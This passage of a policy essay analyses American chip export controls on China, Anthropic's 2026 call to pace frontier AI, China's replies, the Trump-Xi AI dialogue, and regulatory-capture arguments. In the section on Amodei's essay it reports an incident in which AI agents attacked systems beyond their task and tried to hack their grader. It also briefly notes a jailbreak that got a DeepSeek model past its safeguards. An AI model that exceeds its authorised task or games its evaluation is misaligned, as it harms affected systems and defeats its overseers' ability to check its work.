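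A follower would also ask what the leader could still do after the halt. If an agreement banned only large training runs, engineers could still give existing models better software tools or more computing time for each question. They could also test new algorithms in small experiments and save the results until the halt ended. The party with the best models and the most chips would benefit most, and it might still be adding chips. To China, such an agreement could look like the 1963 treaty, a ban on the one method the leader could do without.

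A wider halt would answer that objection, but it would be much harder to verify because small experiments look like ordinary computing. The negotiators of the 1996 test ban had the same difficulty with weapons simulation and left it legal, partly because nobody could verify a ban on calculations.

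## American limits on AI chips for China since 2022

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech of 16 September, President Biden's adviser said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Critics of the nuclear treaties had to infer that the leading countries wanted to stay ahead, but Sullivan said so in public. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department limited the performance of the chips that companies could sell to China.

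The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Until 2022 the United States applied what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. China could buy better technology as American technology improved, so the gap stayed roughly constant. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) gives an example from 2018, when the first Trump administration cut Chinese chipmakers off from only the newest manufacturing equipment. Sullivan said the sliding scale no longer suited the times. The new limit was a fixed number that did not rise as American chips improved.

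### A fixed limit and a growing gap

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. BIS justified the rule on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its citizens without regard for their rights. Exporters could apply for a licence, but BIS would refuse by default.

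The rule covered chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls* (2022). The second was a total processing performance score of 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is handling. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the second limit.

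By Nvidia's published specifications, its later chips left that limit far behind.

| Nvidia chip | Year announced | Total processing performance | Performance of a chip at the 4,800 limit, as a share of this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 96% |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 30% |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 13% |

A rule that kept China two generations behind would have allowed sales of the A100 once the B200 arrived. Because the actual limit was fixed, the A100 stayed banned, and the best chip China could legally buy went from nearly as powerful as the best American chip to about an eighth as powerful, with no change to the rule. A fixed capability trigger in a universal halt wouldn't widen the gap this way, because it would stop the leader too, whereas the chip limit applied only to China.

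Nvidia had kept selling to China by making versions of its chips that calculated as fast as before but had connections slow enough to escape the first limit. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test, so that a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence for a data-centre chip. It also restricted chips scoring as little as 1,600 if their "performance density", which is the score divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. A chip scoring exactly 1,600 would need a licence if its processor was smaller than about 270 square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying weaker modern chips in bulk, while sparing old and inefficient ones.

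A lighter licensing tier covered chips a little below these limits, and one branch of it began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then built the H20 for China, with a score of 2,368. BIS also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In December 2024 it added 140 companies and organisations to its restricted list, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS describes the first aim of the overall policy as choking off China's access to the future of AI.

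### Sales reopen and rented chips close

The second Trump administration tightened the limits and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia to stop selling the H20 to China without a licence, and in July it promised to grant the licences. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the Biden policy "freeze-in-place" and the new one a return to the sliding scale. The argument for returning was commercial. If the limit stays fixed, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will take the Chinese market once it can make better chips than American companies are allowed to sell there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

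In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced sales of the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 and more memory. A rule effective from 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such chips, provided that, among other conditions, American customers had enough supply and an American laboratory had tested the chips (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the requirements). The Compute Law Blog puts the new ceiling at a score of 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers. Phillips-Robins and Tan thought this might mean two million chips.

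Beijing was less keen on these sales than Chinese companies were, because it didn't want them to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. Rhodium Group points to energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically bar the H20 from Chinese data centres, whether or not anyone enforces them. Two weeks after the July reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 had security flaws, and in September 2025 it reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Yet Chinese companies wanted the fastest chips they could get, and by April 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s.

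Chinese developers could also use American chips by renting them in other countries, a gap CSET pointed out in 2023. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. Significant means a combined score above 12 million, counting linked data centres as one. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Exporters also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American buyers. Data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

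The official announcement (BIS, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says those restrictions are meant to keep an edge over China in AI. So four years after Sullivan's speech, and under a different administration, sales of mid-range chips were legal again, but the remaining restrictions were still meant to preserve the American lead.

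### Effects on Chinese developers and chipmakers

The clearest effect of the controls is on how much computing power each country has. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, though Epoch AI's count of deliveries since 2022 suggests about 7 to 1. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the controls. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

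Chinese developers expect the latest rule to hurt them. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot, which usually takes six months between major models, could need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The same report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), also says that Z.ai missed its November date for a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation. The new rule came too late to have caused the delay, but it could push the release into 2027. Z.ai has since released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like one three or four times the size. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

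China's lag in capability doesn't appear to have grown so far, but this is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Chips last for years, and Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained the models that startled American investors in early 2025 partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 revision. Chinese developers could also copy from American models and rent chips abroad, and both have only recently become much harder. Any effect of the controls on the gap is therefore more likely to be visible in 2027 than in 2025.

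Defenders of the controls ask what the gap would be without them. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, raised this question before a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Chhabra believes that China has plenty of electricity and engineers, and that computing power is the only important input where it is well behind. The best American chips were then about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and Chhabra estimated that American designers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. The hundredfold estimate looks high. Rhodium Group reports that Nvidia shipped 3.6 million of its newest chips in roughly the first half of 2025, against estimates of 200,000 to 700,000 or more Huawei chips for the whole year. If Nvidia kept up its pace, that implies a ratio of between 10 and 36 to 1. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese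 companies that the controls hold back.

Critics argue that the controls led China to learn to do without American chips. Rhodium Group writes that they "turbocharged" a drive for self-reliance, and Huawei's progress gives this some support. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so the 910C must score around 12,000, two and a half times the 2022 limit. An American chip within that limit would now be a poor alternative to a Chinese one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the policy has cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars without stopping Chinese companies from keeping pace.

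However, much of Huawei's success came from breaking the rules. It used two little-known Chinese firms to get processor parts from TSMC, so its output overstates what Chinese factories can make. Those factories can't legally buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to make advanced chips in quantity. Self-reliance was also Chinese policy long before 2022. The controls probably gave Chinese customers a much stronger reason to buy from Huawei, while the separate limits on manufacturing equipment kept Huawei from supplying them all. If so, the policy gave the United States some years of advantage, though nobody can yet say how many, but a more determined competitor afterwards.

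### How a later safety threshold would sound in Beijing

If the United States proposed halting AI development at a certain level of capability for everyone's safety, a Chinese negotiator would expect Washington to move the threshold if China ever did well under it. The US government justified its chip limits by citing dangers, and these were real, since fast computers do help in designing nuclear weapons. But Sullivan had already said the aim was to keep as large a lead as possible before the rule appeared, and BIS rewrote the limit after Nvidia found a way to comply with it and still sell good chips.

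American officials have also changed their explanations for the limits after imposing them. In July 2025 Trump's officials said for the first time that they had always meant the H20 ban as leverage in negotiations. Lutnick suggested that China had regained access to the chips in return for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. This record gives China reason to wonder whether the US would later change its explanation for a warning about dangerous AI, even if the warning were sincere.

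Lamb (2022), in an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, discussed Sullivan's speech alongside that year's National Security Strategy and accused the strategy of a "Cold War mentality". Companies that warn about AI have also supported limiting China's progress in it. Chhabra told the senators that the main question was how America could keep China behind "for as long as possible". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for both pacing AI development and tightening chip controls.

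China would also have a more practical reason for suspicion. In Gan's model of a pause, the follower's catch-up time shrinks because the follower keeps adding chips. If the United States kept its export controls during a universal halt, China would add chips more slowly while American companies went on building data centres. China could reasonably treat the halt and the controls as a single offer, however Washington described them.

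### Controls as bargaining power

Defenders of the controls reply that the controls make a mutual halt more likely. They argue that China might accept a halt to avoid falling behind, but would have little reason to stop if it could match American computing power. Chhabra describes the limits on chipmaking equipment as "strategic leverage". The Cairo Review quotes a version of the argument in which the democracies isolate their adversaries until the adversaries are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", but rejects it as naive about great powers. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive advantage using chips from Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan instead of signing an agreement.

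The controls do not rule out agreement on safety, though the critics say they do. In November 2024, two years into the controls, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan has since described the approach on The Cognitive Revolution podcast as "compete like hell" alongside intensive diplomacy. But the nuclear agreement required neither country to give up anything it wanted, so it is weak evidence of whether pressure could produce a halt.

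In Aarne and Petrie's example, the leader needs 1.08 units of value to sign and the follower needs 0.27. If chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the follower will settle for about 0.14, as the defenders say, but the leader will need about 1.22, and the total is still 1.35. This suggests that the controls improve the leader's terms without making more room for a deal, and that they make the leader less willing to accept an equal one.

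Lifting the controls could benefit both sides. Nvidia would gain customers, and Chinese hospitals and factories could run more AI. A halt on training more capable systems might allow such sales if inspectors could check how buyers used the chips. The H20 episode shows that American officials were at least willing to describe chips as something to trade, though a concession already traded for magnets can't be offered again in exchange for a halt.

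That offer also loses value over time, because American chips become less attractive to China as Huawei's improve, and Beijing has been discouraging its companies from depending on American ones. If lifting the controls can secure a halt, it will probably secure more of one in 2027 than in 2032. China would first need to know that the trade was available, and neither Sullivan's speech nor the announcement of November 2026 included an offer to lift the controls in return for anything.

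## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI and China's response

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow down. Four months earlier, his company had explained how the United States could get one to two years ahead of China. Both times, Anthropic asked Washington for much the same measures against Chinese developers, and most of the Chinese criticism in September was about those measures.

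### From a longer lead to a slower pace

Anthropic argued in *2028*, a policy paper dated 14 May 2026, that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". It thought American models were already at least several months ahead. It said Chinese laboratories had stayed that close by smuggling American chips, renting them in other countries, and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic wanted the US government to stop these practices and promote American AI abroad.

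If Washington did so, Anthropic expected the American lead to reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 and to keep growing. China would then match the best American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. If Washington did nothing, Chinese models would trail by only a few months and might win much of the world market with lower prices.

Anthropic also wanted a large lead for safety reasons, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It added that Chinese laboratories took fewer precautions. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.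 Anthropic concluded that safety talks with China would go best while the United States had a large advantage. That is doubtful, because a leader that far ahead has less reason to offer terms that a follower would accept, as Aarne and Petrie's example shows.

The May paper did not suggest that anyone slow down. Anthropic expected America's advantage in chips to compound, since more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. On that view, America had no competitive reason to want an early halt.

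The call to slow down came first from employees of AI companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research themselves.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them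 to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei had seen little sense in a pause when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers had something to study. Amodei believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and proposed three steps:

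1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with due attention to how hard compliance would be to verify.

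None of these steps sets a capability level that would trigger a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so there would be no argument about where to set such a level. A limit on speed can still protect a lead, and Amodei openly wanted to protect one, writing that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

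Amodei also asked the United States to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted a crackdown on smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei expected these measures, done well, to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", when he thought AI would matter most to the balance of power between countries.

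### Replies from two ministries and a newspaper

On 14 September, a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, about the essay. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, and that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development", according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo did not say whether frontier development should slow down.

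The Commerce Ministry's best-known statement is harsher. The ministry issued it on 9 September in response to three American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies the day before of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan's article presents the statement as a reply to Amodei, but his essay came out three days after it. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", offered talks on equal terms, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds a complaint that Washington was tying the interests of a few companies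 to national security.

The Commerce Ministry had objected to one of Amodei's main requests before he published it. Its statement is good evidence of what China thinks about measures against distillation, but it contains nothing about a slowdown.

Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, attacked the essay in an editorial on 13 September. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Chinese text, which Beijing Daily reprinted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), begins by comparing the proposal to a campaign against "involution", a Chinese term for competition in which everybody works harder and nobody gains. The editorial treated this resemblance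 as a disguise. But it also warned that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control", so it treated the danger as real.

Readers outside China often assume Global Times speaks for the government, but this time it went well beyond what either ministry had said about slowing down.

### The charge of "lasting institutional barriers"

Most of the scholars and analysts who criticised the essay by name spoke to Global Times, which chooses whom to quote, so their comments are a poor guide to how many Chinese experts agree. Their arguments are still worth considering separately.

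Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation while wanting to restrict China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought the motive was partly commercial, since cheap Chinese open-weight models were taking business from closed ones like Anthropic's. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that if a company persuades the public that its technology will decide the fate of nations, people start to treat it as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Liu still thought the long-term risks deserved serious attention.

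Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, came closest to making the lock-in charge. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang describes the call to slow down as an attempt by the front-runners to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University explained how that might happen. Established companies can afford safety tests, outside audits and compliance work, but later entrants can't, so the rules would slow the competitors more than the leaders. This objection doesn't depend on Amodei's comments about China, and it applies equally to small American companies.

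As evidence of bad faith, Global Times pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and had agreed to buy more than $100 billion of computing from Amazon over ten years, $45 billion from Nscale and $35 billion from Lambda. The Wall Street Journal had also noted that Anthropic hadn't slowed its own work. These facts are awkward for Amodei, but they don't settle whether he was acting in good faith. He had promised to act alone only on outside evaluators, and wanted companies to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that truly fears disaster still races if it expects its rival to race. Anthropic would probably have kept buying chips in September whether or not it was sincere.

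Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, explained the timing by saying that a leader wants everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder. Such a leader does have that incentive, but it is less clear that Anthropic saw itself that way. In May, the company had expected America's lead to grow if Washington closed the loopholes.

Ma was speaking to Qi (2026), whose article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* extends the charge to the people who opposed Amodei. President Trump had rejected the calls for a slowdown within days. He said they were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium for a similar reason. The experts in Qi's article concluded that both those who wanted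 to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China.

Critics who called both positions containment had a point, because both camps openly wanted America to stay ahead. But if a proposal to slow down and a refusal to slow down both count as containment, the charge can't help China decide which proposals to take seriously. The dispute in Washington is also evidence against a single American plan, as the Senate's vote on the nuclear test ban was in 1999.

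Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, has heard a historical version of this suspicion, that nuclear coordination "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The remark is weak as history, because the Soviet economy had deep troubles of its own and arms control limited a competition that the Soviet Union could afford less easily than the United States. But it reflects a fear that a weaker power can sign a fair agreement with a stronger one and still lose everything later, and better wording wouldn't remove that fear. A single remark can't show how widely Chinese officials share it.

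### Chinese support for limits on AI

Some of the people who distrusted Amodei, including Xiao Qian, had themselves been asking for cooperation on safety. In June, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of essays on AI in China and the United States. In the opening essay, Xiao argues that the two countries should not neglect cooperation on AI safety. The centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019.

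Chinese scientists have also endorsed limits that resemble capability triggers. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in proposing "red lines" for AI. Under one, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They were speaking for themselves, not their governments.

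The Chinese business magazine Caixin objected to the slowdown on different grounds from Global Times. The headline of its editorial means roughly that people should hold firmly to AI's safety limits instead of calling for a slowdown. A slowdown starts at once, whereas a safety limit well above everyone's present systems would let China, which is behind, catch up before it had to stop.

The strongest warnings within the Chinese government have come from the security services. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for China to move faster to set up a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. The day after Amodei's essay, a top security official also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chinese security officials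 thus worry about AI partly because the United States is ahead in it, which gives China a reason to go faster as well as to be careful.

China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to found on 16 July 2026, according to Huanqiu's *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁* (2026). The founders came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States was not among them. The next day, President Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai with a speech titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI ...", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

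Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI and has courted poorer countries in particular, offering them models they can download and a say in the rules. They have good reason to like the offer. But like most of the countries that voted for Baruch's plan, they have little to give up, so their signatures are weak evidence of what would be fair between China and the United States.

### What the autumn talks produced

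Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. At the end of August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said the United States would have to show that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" talks could begin, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside American laboratories, where they could have supplied some of that proof. The Chinese replies quoted in September gave Anthropic no credit for the proposal.

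The talks went ahead anyway. In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). The two sides met in New York on 20 September, and Bessent announced an American proposal for each country to notify the other about AI safety problems. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposal as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks (Caixin, *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

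Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

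Despite the grander name, the announced results included no limit on how capable AI systems could become or how fast they could be developed. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments", that Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

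An incident channel is useful, and it is easy to agree on because neither country has to give up any progress. Like the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, agreeing to it doesn't show whether China would accept a slowdown. Keeping export controls off the agenda probably made the meeting easier to arrange, but it also removed the subject on which China most wanted concessions.

### The slowdown and the restrictions

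Gan's formula for the gap behind a moving leader, (*v* − *a*) / *δ*, can separate the slowdown's effect on America's lead from the effect of the restrictions. Chip controls mostly reduce the follower's own research, *a*, by limiting its computing power, and measures against distillation reduce the rate of diffusion, *δ*. An illustration can start from the earlier example, with its 6-point lead, and assume that the restrictions halve both *a* and *δ* and that pacing halves the leader's speed, *v*.

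| | No new restrictions | New restrictions on the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Leader at full speed | 6 points | 13.5 points |
| Leader at half speed | 2.25 points | 6 points |

A slowdown by the leader alone cuts its lead by more than half, while restrictions alone more than double it. Anthropic's May paper corresponds to the top right of the table and Amodei's essay to the bottom right, where the two effects happen to cancel. Amodei expected the lead to widen, so he must have thought the restrictions would widen it more than the slowdown would narrow it. The changes would take time. With restrictions and no slowdown, the gap would grow about four-fifths of the way from 6 points to 13.5 in two years.

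The hostile reading therefore rests mainly on the restrictions. If Amodei had proposed only that American companies slow down, China would have had every reason to welcome it. The table also gives some evidence that Amodei was sincere. A company that cared only about beating China would have kept to the May plan, because a slowdown by American laboratories would give up much of what the restrictions gain. But this evidence is limited while the slowdown is only a proposal, because Amodei gives up very little by proposing it.

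Amodei had a serious argument for combining a slowdown with the restrictions. In this view, a democracy can safely slow down only if an authoritarian rival doesn't use the time to overtake it, and Amodei thought a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down. The restrictions address this by letting American companies slow down without losing their lead, whatever China decides. They might also make a slowdown more acceptable to politicians like Trump and Johnson, who objected that China would win. According to Anthropic's May paper, a large lead also gives Washington leverage to bring Beijing into an agreement.

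The argument works much better for the second of Amodei's steps than for the third. With restrictions on China in place, American companies can pace themselves without its consent. A global slowdown needs that consent, and the restrictions make China less likely to give it. The order of events would also remind China of the Baruch Plan, because China would bear the restrictions from the start, while the agreement that might justify them would come later, if at all.

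Some Western critics doubt that the lead is worth pursuing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would involve, how long it would have to last, and how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to decide everything else, there is little reason to assume the United States would still control it.

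Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese technology, has criticised Anthropic's China policy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that policy's central aim. Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies widely through their economies, not necessarily those that pioneered them. If AI follows that pattern, being 12 to 24 months ahead at the frontier is worth less than Anthropic supposes, and the United States would be antagonising China for a modest gain. Anthropic accepts in its May paper that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, but maintains that frontier ability matters most. Anthropic may be right if the best systems can soon attack computer networks or do AI research on their own,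 since a lead of a few months might then be decisive before anyone had time to spread the technology.

Events since September have strengthened the suspicious reading. Amodei had asked for Chinese companies to be stopped from renting American chips abroad, among other requests, and the rule of 19 November does much of that. Washington had not required any American company to slow down, and that month Amodei was still setting out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei's request may not have influenced the rule, because Washington had been tightening and adjusting its chip controls for four years. From Beijing, though, the result looks like the top-right cell of the table.

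Removing the restrictions wouldn't resolve every Chinese objection, because a shared slowdown can also protect a lead. If both countries halved their speed, a gap of 6 points would stay at 6, but China would need 12 months instead of six to reach America's present level. A fairer rule would let China advance at full speed until it caught up, then limit both countries. That would require the United States to give up its lead, which neither Amodei nor Trump has offered to do.

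## Leading AI companies and their smaller rivals

Liu Dian objects that established companies can afford audits and paperwork that newcomers can't. This is an old argument in American economics, and it offers a reason a company might ask the government for regulation. Amodei's American critics have used it as readily as his Chinese critics.

### How a company can profit from regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can keep newcomers out of an industry by law, which companies can't do themselves. Each company that benefits from such a rule gains enough to lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to oppose it. Economists call the result regulatory capture. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American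 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found stricter limits where trucks threatened the railways' short-haul business.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. It gains if the rule hurts its rivals so much that the price it can charge rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Unlike a price war, this strategy is profitable immediately and doesn't require rivals to go out of business.

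Suppose a safety law requires audits, security work and compliance staff that cost every AI developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. A company with $40 billion in sales pays 0.05% of its revenue. A company with $200 million in sales pays 10%, and if it had been making a profit of $16 million, it now loses $4 million. If it closes and customers worth $50 million in sales move to the large company, which keeps half of that as profit, the large company gains $25 million and ends up $5 million better off after paying its own compliance costs. If the law had exempted companies with sales below $500 million, the small company would have kept its customers and the large one would be $20 million worse off.

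A related effect followed the European Union's data protection law, which came into force in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Google gained market share even though it had not campaigned for the law, so a rule can favour the largest company without anyone planning it.

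Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules find political support. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers backed them because the bans closed legal shops for the day. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' arguments while serving both groups. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, casting people who fear the technology as Baptists and the chief executives who would profit from licensing as bootleggers. But fears about AI aren't wrong just because some executives would profit from licensing, and an executive who would profit may also share those fears.

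### Who would bear the cost of Amodei's November plan

Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November 2026, and Lifland (2026) quotes much of it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Companies could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

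Testing, assessments and evaluators are largely fixed costs. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers. The power to block training goes further. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls it close to a licence to train, and licensing is the kind of control over entry that Stigler thought industries wanted most.

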